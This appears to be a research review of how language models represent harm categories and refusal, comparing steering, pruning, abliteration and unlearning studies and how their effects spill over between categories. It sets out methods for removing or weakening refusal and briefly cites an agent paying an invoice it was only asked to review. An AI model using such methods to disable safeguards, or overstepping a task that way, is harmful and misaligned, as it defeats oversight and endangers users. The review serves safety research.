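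The categories remained related throughout training but did not merge into one direction. Violence and non-violent crime stayed close to the general direction, while privacy stayed furthest from it. Training the model to follow instructions moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer, but the differences persisted in the final model.

Much the same grouping of categories was present before training began, so the apparent core with parts may not be a result of training. An untrained network has random weights, so its grouping can only reflect properties of the text, such as which words the prompts contain. All seven directions also had the same Alpaca baseline at every stage.

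Two further tests show that the directions changed during training. The early directions separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9, but this fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 when a language model rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary. Performance on the rewritten prompts improved as training progressed. The researchers also used directions from different stages of training to steer the finished model. The earliest directions made its output incoherent or had no consistent effect on refusals. Directions from about 100,000 training steps onwards had modest, predictable effects, and those from after pretraining had much stronger effects.

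The model therefore learned directions that influence its behaviour, but the cosines between them barely showed this. A map of the categories in a trained model can count as evidence of what the model learned only after it is compared with the same map in an untrained model.

### Using category directions as a defence

A defence might need to address both the shared core and the category-specific parts, which is a practical reason to distinguish them. In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed CAM-Steer, a steering method for prompts that involve several harms at once, such as a request that combines a privacy violation with fraud.

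CAM-Steer stores the mean activation on unsafe prompts for each of seven BeaverTails categories, and the mean activation on a shared pool of 200 safe prompts. It gives each new prompt a risk score between 0 and 1 for each category, based on how much closer the prompt's activation is to that category's unsafe mean than to the safe mean. It then combines the seven directions from unsafe to safe, weighting each by its risk score. Finally, it rotates the activation towards the combined direction by an angle that depends on the same scores, which leaves the activation's length unchanged.

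Simplified versions of the method help show what the category-specific information contributes. The table gives the defence success rate, which is the percentage of responses to harmful prompts that GPT-4.1-mini judged safe.

| Steering method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.43 | 72.43 | 94.43 |
| One pooled risk score and direction | 88.00 | 87.93 | 96.21 |
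| Seven risk scores, directions weighted equally | 91.93 | 90.07 | 96.19 |
| Full CAM-Steer | 93.79 | 92.71 | 97.50 |

The pooled version achieved about three-quarters of the full improvement in Llama but only a fifth in Qwen, so a single general direction helps both models, but to very different degrees. Much of the remaining gain in both models came from having seven risk scores, even when every direction had equal weight. Category-specific information seems to have helped at least as much in deciding when and how strongly to intervene as in which way to steer. The common safe pool may have contributed, since it makes the seven directions more alike.

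The researchers also tested Qwen on BeaverTails' other seven categories without computing any new directions. If there is a general core, the defence should carry over to these categories. The defence success rate rose only from 94.07% to 95.57%, but the model had little room to improve. Unsafe responses fell from 83 to 62 out of 1,400, a reduction of 25%, compared with 54% in the original seven categories. This gives a spillover ratio of 0.47.

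That ratio is what a core and parts of equal strength would produce, but it depends on a difference of 21 responses. Two independent samples of this size would typically differ by about 0.8 percentage points by chance. The new categories are also not entirely new, because BeaverTails prompts can have several labels. Some prompts about terrorism could have been used to compute the violence direction, and terrorism and organised crime accounted for six of the 21 responses. A harder set of prompts that excluded every example with a label from the original seven categories would be a better test.

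### What would count against the view

The calculation that produces category residuals always finds a core and parts, because any vector can be split into a component along a chosen direction and a remainder at right angles to it. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), which uses a similar split to find directions that work across different settings, notes that requiring right angles makes the split unique. It treats this requirement as a useful idealisation, without assuming that the model's true directions are at right angles. Evidence for the view must therefore come from predictions that could turn out to be false.

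This view predicts that the category-specific parts (the residuals) influence harm judgements or refusals more than a random direction of the same length does. If none had, there would have been no reason to prefer this view to the one-concept view. The hate and adult content residuals did have effects, though perhaps only by acting through the shared core.

If this view is right, different harms should also share a core when each has its own matched baseline. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) reports the kind of result that would contradict this. It compares harmful content with unsafe tool use, such as an AI agent paying an invoice that the user only asked it to review. The directions for the two had a cosine near zero through most layers of both models tested. Directions from separate halves of the same data had cosines of up to 0.81 and 0.87, so noise does not explain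 the lack of similarity. If matched pairs for malware and hate speech gave the same result, those two categories would have no common core, at least none that a single direction can represent. The existing result suggests that any shared core of harm does not extend to unsafe tool use.

The strictest version of the view also predicts a pattern across categories. Suppose that each category vector consists of one common core, with a strength *s* that varies by category, and a part that overlaps with nothing else. The dot product of categories A and B is then *s*(A) × *s*(B). For any four categories,

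(A·B) × (C·D) = (A·C) × (B·D)

because both sides equal the product of all four strengths. The same equation holds for cosines.

The refusal directions in Gemma fail this test when it includes refusals unrelated to harm. For example, the cosine between the directions for hate speech and crime, multiplied by the cosine between those for requests that treat the model as a person and incomplete questions, is 0.42. Pairing hate speech with requests that treat the model as a person, and crime with incomplete questions, gives 0.17. A single shared core would make these two products equal. A baseline shared by otherwise unrelated categories would too, because it would make all the dot products equal, so neither can explain the difference.

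The four SorryBench categories come much closer to passing the test. The three ways of pairing hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and unqualified advice give 0.67, 0.69 and 0.60. A single core is a reasonable approximation for these categories, although a shared baseline would also pass.

A defender of the view could explain the first failure by adding a second core for refusals unrelated to harm, and explain further failures the same way. With enough partly shared components, the view would fit any transfer matrix. Researchers can avoid this by estimating the core and the parts from one experiment and using them to predict the results of another. For example, the weak malware residual and strong hate residual suggest that ablating the general harm vector should impair a model's recognition of malware more than its recognition of hate speech. If both declined equally, that would be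 evidence against the view's claim that the hate speech component contributes independently to recognition.

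## Does the spillover survive when refusal is removed?

Harm categories might have only refusal in common. If so, an intervention on malware that made the model more likely to refuse would also reduce its hate speech, but this spillover would disappear in a model that couldn't refuse. If the categories share something about harm itself, the spillover should remain even in that model.

An example with invented numbers shows how removing refusal separates these possibilities. Suppose a model refuses half of all hate speech requests, and its answers to the rest have an average harmfulness of 0.8. Its overall harmfulness score is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. An intervention on malware could cut this to 0.08 in two ways.

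| Effect of the intervention on hate speech | Score with refusal intact | Score with refusal removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| The model refuses 90% of requests | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| The answers become 80% less harmful | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The one-concept and shared-core views both predict that spillover will survive when refusal is removed. The surface-cue view is compatible with either result. Spillover should disappear if it depends on suspicious wording in requests triggering refusal, but it should survive if the intervention spreads through the format of the answers, such as numbered steps. Surviving spillover would therefore rule out an explanation based on refusal alone, but not every explanation based on surface cues.

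### Spillover in models that rarely refuse

Orgad and colleagues built this control into their main test. They also pruned the models' refusal weights and began each answer with a compliant opening. Their transfer matrix shows that pruning on one harm category still reduced harmful answers in others, so increased refusal can't be the main reason for the spillover.

Pruning refusal weights did not quite remove all refusal. Without the compliant opening, it lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests from 85% to 11%, and Qwen2.5-14B's from 100% to 19%. Some of Llama's sample answers still contain fragments of refusal language, such as "we must not advise against providing this information", repeated in a loop. Qwen-14B's samples repeat a single letter, which looks more like a lost ability to answer than a leftover refusal.

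When refusal is intact, it does account for some of the effects of pruning. Orgad and colleagues tested this with harmless questions about personal finance, a subject close to requests that models learn to decline. After pruning for harmful answers, Llama's refusals of these questions rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models refused no more than 1.4% of them, but apologies rose from zero to 73.0% of responses in Qwen-14B and 45.9% in Qwen-32B, usually followed by an answer. A matrix of refusal rates would therefore show large spillover to financial advice in Llama and almost none in Qwen, although pruning made all three models more likely to refuse or apologise.

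### Separability at different stages of training

Orgad and colleagues also examined when the ability to produce harmful answers becomes separable from useful abilities. They pruned each model version at many strengths, then found the largest reduction in harmful answers among the strengths that lowered trivia accuracy by no more than 0.10. The table gives these reductions for three stages of OLMo-3's training and for Mistral-Instruct, which had learned to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training. All the answers began with a compliant opening.

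| Model | Reduction with refusal intact | Reduction with refusal removed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 after supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo-3 after DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 90.4% | 39.7% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning reduced OLMo-3's harmful answers largely by making it refuse more. Its refusal rate rose from 46% to 96%, and over half of the reduction disappeared once the researchers removed refusal. After DPO, nearly all of the reduction remained without refusal, so pruning was impairing the harmful answers themselves.

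These percentages measure how separable harmful abilities are from harmless ones, not transfer between harm categories. Suppose a model used one set of weights to write malware and a separate set to write hate speech, and used neither to answer trivia questions. Pruning on a mixture of harmful requests could remove both abilities without affecting trivia, so separability would be perfect even though the two categories shared no weights. If both categories instead relied on the same weights as trivia, transfer would be strong but separability poor. A transfer matrix for each stage of training would show whether the categories also came to share more weights.

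Different starting points don't explain the jump between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, because the unpruned checkpoints had similar harmfulness scores with refusal removed, between 0.60 and 0.64. The jump also appears under a stricter limit of 0.05 on lost trivia accuracy, where the reductions were 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 83.1% after DPO and 72.8% after reinforcement learning. The order of DPO and reinforcement learning depends on the limit, though. The comparison with Mistral is less even, because a loss of 0.10 is about 15% of Mistral's trivia accuracy but about 23% of OLMo-3's.

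DPO could have this effect because it lowers the probability of rejected answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning on refusals only makes refusals more probable. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' results for Vicuna, in which refusal training barely reduced the probability of harmful answers and DPO made them very improbable. But DPO was also an extra stage of training after supervised fine-tuning, so any additional training might have had the same effect. Orgad and colleagues do not identify the cause.

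They found a similar trend with size. The ability to produce harmful answers was inseparable from general ability in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, separable with significant damage to general ability at 7 billion, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion. They suggest that harmful abilities also become more shared as models grow. The experiment doesn't establish this, since it measured how separable harmful abilities are from general ability and left refusal intact.

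### Where a model registers harm

Spillover in harmful answers does not show whether models also share a judgement of harm across malware and hate speech. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* examines how that judgement relates to refusal. Chat templates add a few formatting tokens after the user's request. When Zhao and colleagues removed these tokens, models often stopped refusing the same harmful requests. This suggested that models decide whether to refuse after reading the request, so the researchers compared activations at the end of the request with those at the end of the whole prompt.

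The informative cases were the harmful instructions that the model wrongly accepted and the harmless ones that it wrongly refused. At the end of the instruction, activations for the accepted harmful instructions were close to those for other harmful instructions. By the end of the prompt, they were closer to those for accepted harmless instructions. Activations for the refused harmless instructions moved from the harmless group to the refused group. Activations therefore seem to reflect harmfulness at the earlier position and whether the model will refuse at the later one.

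Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. *HARC* also finds that the two directions separate in the late layers of newer models. These models also internally represent the harmfulness of their own answers while generating them.

The harmfulness signal can persist when refusal fails. Zhao and colleagues used it to detect persuasive jailbreaks that had succeeded against Qwen2. It caught 75% of them, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content, caught 17.8%. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions left the signal largely unchanged.

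### The reply-inversion test

Adding either direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, so you can't tell them apart by counting refusals. Zhao and colleagues designed the reply-inversion test to make the two directions produce opposite answers. They described what a user wanted, asked whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual association of agreeable words with harmless requests and negative words with harmful ones. The table gives their two examples.

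| What the user wants | Answer without steering | Answer after changing harmfulness | Answer after adding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| To make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The cake example is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than encourage refusal, because a general push towards declining would be unlikely to make a model say "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction left the answer at "No", which the researchers take as a sign that the model's judgement had not changed.

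The bomb example complicates that conclusion. Adding the refusal direction changes the model's answer to "No", more likely because the direction makes negative words more probable for any question than because the model now considers making a bomb harmless. Zhao and colleagues describe the direction as triggering words with the meaning of refusal. If so, the model would also say "No" about the cake whether or not its judgement had changed. The test is therefore clearer evidence of what the harmfulness direction does than of whether the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. Neutral answers, such as the letters A and B in varying order, would remove this ambiguity.

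Steering experiments on OLMo-3 also suggest that harmfulness is only one influence on refusal. When Maruyama and Pace added harm directions to the finished model, its refusal rate on a mixture of harmful and harmless questions rose from about 31% to nearly 100% in some cases. Subtracting the directions lowered the rate only modestly. If refusal depended only on the harmfulness signal, weakening that signal should have lowered the rate more.

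### What uniform refusals can hide

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions varied between risk categories, while refusal directions were more consistent. An intervention on refusal could therefore spread evenly from malware to hate speech even if the model represented the two harms quite differently. Two other results fit this pattern. Joad and colleagues found that steering with different refusal directions changed Gemma's refusal rate in similar ways. Park and colleagues found that a hate speech residual in Qwen greatly increased judgements of harm but caused almost no refusals.

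Part of the contrast may come from where the researchers read the activations. The last token of an instruction is a word or part of one, which varies between prompts and may be typical of a category. The last token of the whole prompt is always the same piece of formatting, and at that point the model is about to begin a similar apology for most harmful requests. Directions from the earlier position would then differ more between categories even if the underlying judgement of harm were the same. Computing directions for harmless topics at both positions would show how much variation to expect.

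### Producing, refusing, explaining and detecting

Orgad and colleagues separated the four abilities by pruning the weights for one and measuring the others. The table shows the results when they pruned the weights for harmful answers. They wrote the start of each response because the pruned models otherwise refused almost every request to explain why something was harmful.

| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen-14B before | Qwen-14B after |
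|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests labelled harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests labelled harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

Pruning nearly eliminated harmful answers in both models, but they could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger reasonably well. Llama's detection did suffer, as it began to label about a third of harmless requests as harmful. Pruning can therefore remove most of a model's ability to produce harm while largely preserving its understanding of harm, though the separation is less clean than the scores on harmful requests alone suggest.

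Pruning refusal did more damage to understanding. Qwen-14B labelled only 18% of harmful requests as harmful under the more aggressive of two methods, and 63% under the gentler one. After the aggressive pruning, its explanations remained fluent but often made no sense. For example, its objections to a request for instructions on creating a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, included the time and expense of building one.

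This side effect matters for the transfer matrix because the researchers used aggressive refusal pruning there too. If it impaired recognition similarly, spillover between harmful answers does not depend on the model being able to say that a request is harmful. The weights behind those answers could still share something about harm, but it would not be the ability that a direct question measures.

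After detection was pruned, Qwen labelled 99% of harmful requests as not harmful, yet still refused 81% of them when asked to carry them out. Refusal may therefore not require recognising harm, but the pruning may instead have removed the model's ability to answer "yes". The pruned model also answered "No" for every harmless request, and its average on six reasoning and reading tests, one of which consists of yes/no questions, fell from 0.66 to 0.51.

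Llama is the clearest exception to the separation. Orgad and colleagues found no way to prune its ability to detect harm without damaging its trivia accuracy and the coherence of its text. At higher pruning strengths, all three collapsed. They infer that harm detection in Llama is closely linked to basic language abilities. Pruning can remove most of Llama's harmful answers while preserving much of its ability to recognise harm, but not the reverse.

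The four weight sets overlap little. A Jaccard index below 0.033 means that two sets of equal size share no more than about 6% of their weights. But the two methods of pruning refusal in Llama selected sets that overlapped by only 0.02%, and pruning either set made the model stop refusing. If nearly disjoint sets can support the same ability, a small overlap is weak evidence that two abilities have separate mechanisms. The changes in behaviour after pruning are better evidence.

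### A harm signal in models without refusal

Reading a model's activations avoids relying on its answers to yes/no questions. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared three versions of four small models (0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters): one without instruction training, one trained as an assistant, and an "abliterated" copy of the assistant. Abliteration edits a model's weights to remove the refusal direction described in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024).

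In each model version, Llorente-Saguer used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless Alpaca tasks to find a direction that separated the two groups. Across the 12 models, these directions distinguished harmful from harmless test prompts with an average AUROC of 0.982. The abliterated models' scores were within 0.003 of the original assistants' scores, so removing refusal barely changed how well the directions separated the prompts.

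Much of the signal also seems to exist before safety training. In three of the four model families, a harm direction found before instruction training worked in the finished assistant with an AUROC at most 0.010 below that of the assistant's own direction. In Gemma-3, the AUROC was 0.057 lower and the harm direction had turned by 73 degrees, though the finished model still had a readable signal along its new direction.

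A readable signal is not necessarily a concept of harm. In the test data, every AdvBench request ended with a full stop, while almost no Alpaca task ended with any punctuation. That difference alone separated the two collections with an AUROC above 0.99 until Llorente-Saguer removed it. Other differences in wording may remain, and Maruyama and Pace obtained high scores even from an untrained network. However, the directions also distinguished harmful requests in two new collections from XSTest's harmless but alarming prompts, with an average AUROC of at least 0.975. Alarming vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain this, but sentence form could have helped, because XSTest's prompts are mostly questions and the harmful ones are mostly instructions.

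The direction also depends on how researchers read the activations. Llorente-Saguer's main method took the highest value of each activation component across all the tokens in a prompt. On the same chat-formatted prompts, this gave a direction about 73 degrees from the one found at the last token, where researchers usually find the refusal direction. Removing the last-token direction changed the main method's detection performance by no more than 0.020. Harmful prompts therefore differ from harmless ones in more than one way, and the model doesn't necessarily use any of these directions. This also limits what the low cosine Zhao and colleagues found between the harmfulness and refusal directions can show, because they read the two at different tokens.

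Llorente-Saguer's directions came from a mixture of harms, so their success does not show that recognition transfers between categories. One could test this directly in an abliterated model by finding a direction that separates malware requests alone from matched harmless requests, then checking whether it also identifies hate speech. The experiments on explanation also used mixed harms, so they do not answer the question either.

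Of the four abilities, the evidence for sharing between categories is therefore strongest for producing harmful answers, since pruning on one category still affects others when the model can hardly refuse. Refusal also looks shared, but a model can decline requests from different categories in the same way without judging their harm in the same way. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that this judgement differs more between categories than refusal does.

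## Is the spillover even, or does it follow similarity between categories?

Pruning a model's malware weights also made its answers to hate speech requests less harmful, but the size of such spillover may vary between categories. If a model has one concept of harm, an intervention on malware should change its responses to hate speech requests about as much as its responses to fraud requests. Intervening on hate speech should also change its malware responses by a similar amount. If spillover comes from surface cues or partly shared components, it should be strongest between similar categories. An intervention on malware should then affect fraud responses more than hate speech responses, because malware and fraud requests both often involve deception and avoiding detection.

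The prediction of symmetry needs a qualification. In the four-feature toy model, a category with stronger features appears to transfer less, so the ratios can differ by direction even when a single shared feature causes all the spillover. Multiplying the two ratios removes this effect:

(A·B ÷ A·A) × (A·B ÷ B·B) = (cosine between A and B)²

On the one-concept view, this product should be close to 1. It should be lower if the categories share only some features.

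### Unlearning refusals in two domains

The Mistral ratios of 0.35 and 1.39 come from a larger set of experiments by Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026). In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, they trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to stop refusing requests about either cybersecurity or safety, then measured refusals in seven domains. They collected each model's refusals in the target domain and trained the model to make them less probable. The loss has the same form as the third term in Zhang and colleagues' method, but it penalises refusals instead of harmful answers. Cybersecurity training used 620 refusals from Mistral and 700 from Qwen, while safety training used 637 prompts.

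The table gives the spillover ratios calculated from their refusal rates.

| Measured domain | Mistral, cybersecurity unlearned | Qwen, cybersecurity unlearned | Mistral, safety unlearned | Qwen, safety unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | target | target | 1.39 | 1.06 |
| Safety | 0.35 | 0.08 | target | target |
| Bias | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Toxicity | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
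| Sensitive content | −0.04 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Medical and legal | 0.15 | 0.00 | 1.04 | 0.25 |
| Privacy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.27 |

Unlearning cybersecurity refusals had little effect on most other domains, while unlearning safety refusals affected nearly all of them. In both models, unlearning safety refusals reduced cybersecurity refusals proportionally more than it reduced safety refusals.

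The contrast is clearest for bias. Mistral's score fell from 96.5% to 94.5% after the cybersecurity intervention, but to 39.5% after the safety intervention. In this test, the model reads about an ambiguous situation, such as a Muslim person and a Jewish person both fleeing the scene of a bombing, and is asked who was responsible. The score is the share of answers that a judge model finds unbiased, rather than a refusal rate in the usual sense, and saying that the answer is unclear counts as a success. After the safety intervention, Mistral gave a biased answer about 60% of the time. The intervention had changed what the model said about religious groups, as well as how often it declined to answer.

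### Why the two directions differ

Mushtaq and colleagues also found the asymmetry when they fine-tuned the models on harmful answers in each domain, so the unlearning method did not cause it. The ratio from cybersecurity to safety was 0.23 in Mistral and 0.18 in Qwen, and the ratio from safety to cybersecurity was 1.03 in Mistral and 1.09 in Qwen.

Different starting rates explain part of the unevenness. Mistral originally refused 94% of safety requests but only 67% of cybersecurity requests, so a ceiling effect would hide more of the change in safety. Log-odds (the natural logarithm of the refusal rate divided by the compliance rate) roughly correct for this. The table compares ratios based on proportional changes in refusal rates with ratios based on changes in log-odds.

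| Model and measure | Cybersecurity to safety | Safety to cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, refusal rates | 0.35 | 1.39 |
| Mistral, log-odds | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Qwen, refusal rates | 0.08 | 1.06 |
| Qwen, log-odds | 0.33 | 0.83 |

On this scale, the untouched domain no longer changes more than the target, and Mistral's asymmetry becomes fairly small. The product of the two log-odds ratios is 0.55 for Mistral and 0.27 for Qwen, equivalent to cosines of about 0.74 and 0.52. These values fit partial sharing better than a single concept, but they are rough. Qwen initially refused 98% of safety requests, and at that rate, one or two refusals more or fewer change the log-odds considerably.

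The breadth of the safety label could explain much of the remaining asymmetry. The label covers only physical safety, but its training prompts came from four public benchmarks, while the cybersecurity prompts all came from one. A language model sorted the safety prompts and had to give each a single label, so some that also concerned cybersecurity may have ended up under safety.

An example with invented numbers shows why breadth matters. In this example, every narrow topic has a shared harm feature and a feature of its own, both of strength 1. Cybersecurity is one such topic, and safety is an even mixture of four others. Training on cybersecurity changes its own refusals by 2 units and safety refusals by 1, so the ratio of spillover to direct change is 0.5. Training on the mixture changes the shared feature fully but each topic's own feature by only a quarter, because only a quarter of the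 examples contain it. Safety refusals then change by 1.25 and cybersecurity refusals by 1, for a ratio of 0.8.

If cybersecurity prompts made up one of the four parts of the safety mixture, the ratios would rise to 0.63 and 1. Mistral's log-odds ratios, 0.63 and 0.88, are close to these. A broad label can therefore produce about as much asymmetry as Mistral shows, even if every topic relates to every other in the same way.

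The safety intervention also targeted warnings, not just refusals. Mushtaq and colleagues print three safety prompts, including "Should I put a fork in a wall socket?" Qwen originally answered all three with sensible warnings, and unlearning made such responses less probable. A model that learns to avoid caution in general would also do worse on the bias test, where the cautious answer is usually correct. The spread from safety to bias could therefore come from a shared style of answer, without any shared representation of harm.

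Refusals of harmless prompts help to distinguish these explanations. In Qwen, such refusals fell almost as much as refusals of safety requests (a ratio of 0.98), so a general loss of caution could explain much of the spread. Mistral's spread was more specific to sensitive requests. Its scores for cybersecurity, bias, privacy and medical or legal requests fell by 59% to 85%, but the corresponding ratio was only 0.29.

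Qwen's asymmetry is also harder to interpret because its two unlearning runs used different training methods. One used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals fixed. LoRA training on safety produced the version of Qwen that wrote its refusals as code, so for that run the researchers retrained all the weights instead. This gave the safety intervention more freedom to change behaviour elsewhere. Mistral's two runs both used LoRA, so they are the fairer comparison.

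Even in Mistral, the safety figures may come from different sets of test prompts. They are whole percentages in the cybersecurity experiment but include values such as 36.55% in the safety experiment, so the number of prompts probably differed. Repeating the safety intervention on one narrow topic, with the same test set throughout and starting rates close to those for cybersecurity, would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

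### Whether similarity predicts the spread

Mushtaq and colleagues argue that spillover follows the similarity between the original model's representations of the concepts. For each concept, they took the activations at the end of 200 prompts and subtracted their mean. They used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the results varied most, and took this as the concept's vector. They then measured the cosine between this vector and the activations for prompts about each of the other concepts. They used layer 5 because earlier research suggested that the early-middle layers determine whether a model refuses.

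In Mistral, the cybersecurity vector was most similar to safety prompts, while the safety vector overlapped broadly with all the other concepts. Spillover in Mistral followed the same pattern. The researchers plot the similarities and describe a "notable correlation", but give no coefficient.

Two interventions are too few to establish such a correlation. The match consists mainly of one narrow concept that affected little and one broad concept that affected a lot. Breadth could explain both how similar a concept's vector is to those of other domains and how much the intervention affected them. Subtracting the mean removes what a concept's prompts have in common, so the vector describes how those prompts differ. Prompts on many topics differ in many ways, and some of those differences will probably resemble features of other domains. The method also uses no harmless prompts, so similar topics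 or sentence forms could produce a high cosine even if the harms are not similar.

If spillover depends on stable similarities between concepts, unlearning safety refusals should affect the other six domains in much the same order in Mistral and Qwen. The rank correlation between the two orders is only 0.09. Cybersecurity comes first in both models, but privacy comes second in Mistral and fifth in Qwen, and the reverse is true of sensitive content.

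Some of this disagreement must be noise, because Mistral's low starting rates for sensitive content and privacy make those ratios unstable. The models may also represent the domains differently. But Park and colleagues found that the effects of category residuals on harm judgements ranked in nearly the same order in three models, so models don't always differ this much.

The cybersecurity intervention in Qwen does not fit the proposed pattern well either. It reduced refusals by 10.4 percentage points for sensitive content but by only 7 for safety, even though safety was the domain most similar to cybersecurity in Mistral.

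Refusal directions give another reason to doubt that similarity reliably predicts spillover. The hate speech and crime directions that Joad and colleagues computed in Gemma are so close that ablating one should also remove about 84% of the other's squared length. The two ablations should therefore have similar effects, but ablating the crime direction overturned 14.1% of refusals, while ablating the hate speech direction overturned 0.4%. Either the small difference between the directions matters a lot, or the effect of ablation depends on details that cosine similarity does not capture.

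### Two small studies that disagree

An informal experiment posted on an online forum reports separate refusal directions in Llama-2-7B. The experimenters compared safety requests, such as asking how to make explosives, with policy requests, such as asking for the secret keywords that make the model refuse. Each category had its own harmless prompts, so a shared baseline could not make the directions look similar. The cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.35. When the experimenters removed the safety direction, the model started answering harmful safety requests but still refused policy requests.

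This is direct evidence that one kind of refusal can change without another changing, though the kinds involved may not be refusals of different harms. A request for a model's secret rules resembles a request for information that the model doesn't have. Joad and colleagues also found that removing a safety direction had less effect on refusals unrelated to harm.

The experimenters then computed a direction for each of five harm categories, using 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts per category. Weapons and cybercrime formed one group, with a cosine of 0.63 between their directions. Self-harm, privacy breaches and fraud formed another, with cosines of 0.71 to 0.79. Cosines between the two groups were only 0.32 to 0.37.

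The grouping does not follow any obvious similarity in meaning, since fraud was much closer to self-harm than to cybercrime. The experimenters took each category's direction from the layer that worked best for it, which ranged from layer 10 to layer 12. The two groups could therefore partly reflect the choice of layers. The experimenters also ran no removal tests between the five categories, so the groups may not predict spillover.

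Tucker and Leon (2026), by contrast, extracted refusal directions from several knowledge domains, compared them, and concluded in *Domain-Specificity of Refusal Representations in Large Language Models* that one universal direction mediates refusal. They argue that removing it would compromise safeguards in every domain.

The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because researchers could describe the same geometry as one shared direction with variations or as several related directions. Even a cosine of 0.35 is far above chance in Llama-2-7B's activation space, so the safety and policy directions have something in common. The removal test is more informative because it measures behaviour, but testing refusals of secret rules gives only weak evidence about whether removing a malware direction would leave refusals of hate speech intact.

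### Larger comparisons

More recent experiments cover more categories and mostly find broad spillover. *C-ΔΘ* edits models to refuse one category at a time, then tests the edited models on prompts from a different collection. The table gives the percentage of requests that Gemma-3-4B refused.

| Measured category | Unedited | Crime edit | Hate edit | Health edit | Legal edit | Sexual content edit |
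|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 63.9 | 92.8 | 85.0 | 93.9 | 85.6 | 92.2 |
| Hate | 65.0 | 92.5 | 83.8 | 91.2 | 86.2 | 93.8 |
| Health | 10.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 70.0 |
| Legal | 30.0 | 95.0 | 55.0 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| Sexual content | 70.0 | 90.0 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 97.5 |

Every edit increased refusals in every category. If similarity determined the size of the effect, each category's own edit should increase its refusals the most. In Gemma this happened only for sexual content, and the hate edit had the smallest effect of the five on hateful requests. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern. In four of the ten cases across the two models, the category's own edit had the smallest effect or tied for the smallest.

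This is partly because the edits differed in strength. The researchers tuned each one separately to get high refusal in the target category without too many refusals of harmless prompts. The hate edit was mild. It raised Gemma's refusal rate on harmless prompts from 0.4% to 1.2%, while the legal edit raised it to 11.2%. The health figures are also unreliable, because they change in steps of ten points and so probably come from about ten prompts.

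A general tendency to refuse is unlikely to explain all of the spread. The crime edit increased Gemma's refusals of legal requests from 30% to 95%, but increased its refusals of harmless prompts to only 2.8%. The training method may have contributed, however, because every edit used the same stock refusals. On the surface-cue view, shared outputs of this kind would cause even spillover.

Two other studies find effects well beyond the target category. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, report that interventions based on cybersecurity prompts reduced refusals of misinformation requests by an average of 22.3 percentage points across 24 models, and refusals of cybercrime requests by 15.5 points. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, found that training models to comply with one category of harmful request made them comply almost equally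 with the others, though privacy training was the main exception.

These results suggest that a category's vulnerability can matter more than its resemblance to the target. Models may simply refuse misinformation requests less firmly, so that even an intervention aimed at another category overcomes the refusal. Each column of a transfer matrix would then be high or low throughout, whichever category researchers intervened on. Similarity would appear as an additional effect, such as refusals of fraud requests falling further after a malware intervention than fraud's usual vulnerability would predict.

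*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) similarly separates overall safety from category-specific effects, but without intervening on models. Across its 18 harm categories, models that are safer in one category are usually safer in the rest. After the analysis accounts for this overall level of safety, the remaining correlations average 0.027 between prompts in the same category and 0.004 between prompts in different ones, so category membership adds very little. But a company that works hard on safety will probably improve every category at once, so the correlations do not show that changing one category would change another.

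The strongest evidence for groups of related categories comes from the weights involved in refusal. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) ranks the rows of a model's weight matrices by their contribution to refusing or complying, and compares the top 1% for each category. In a Qwen3 model, the top rows for hate overlapped substantially with those for crime, and the top rows for medical requests with those for legal ones. The Jaccard index between categories from different groups was at most 0.13. The same grouping appeared, more weakly, in Llama-3.1-8B.

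By contrast, *C-ΔΘ* found no obvious groups in Llama-3.1-8B. It compared the top 20% of components for five categories, and every pair had a Jaccard index between 0.54 and 0.61. Random selections of 20% would have an index of about 0.11, and random selections of 1% about 0.005, so both results are far above chance, even for dissimilar categories. The different cutoffs may explain why the results differ, because a broad selection may mostly capture components that all refusals use, while a narrower one reveals more of the differences.

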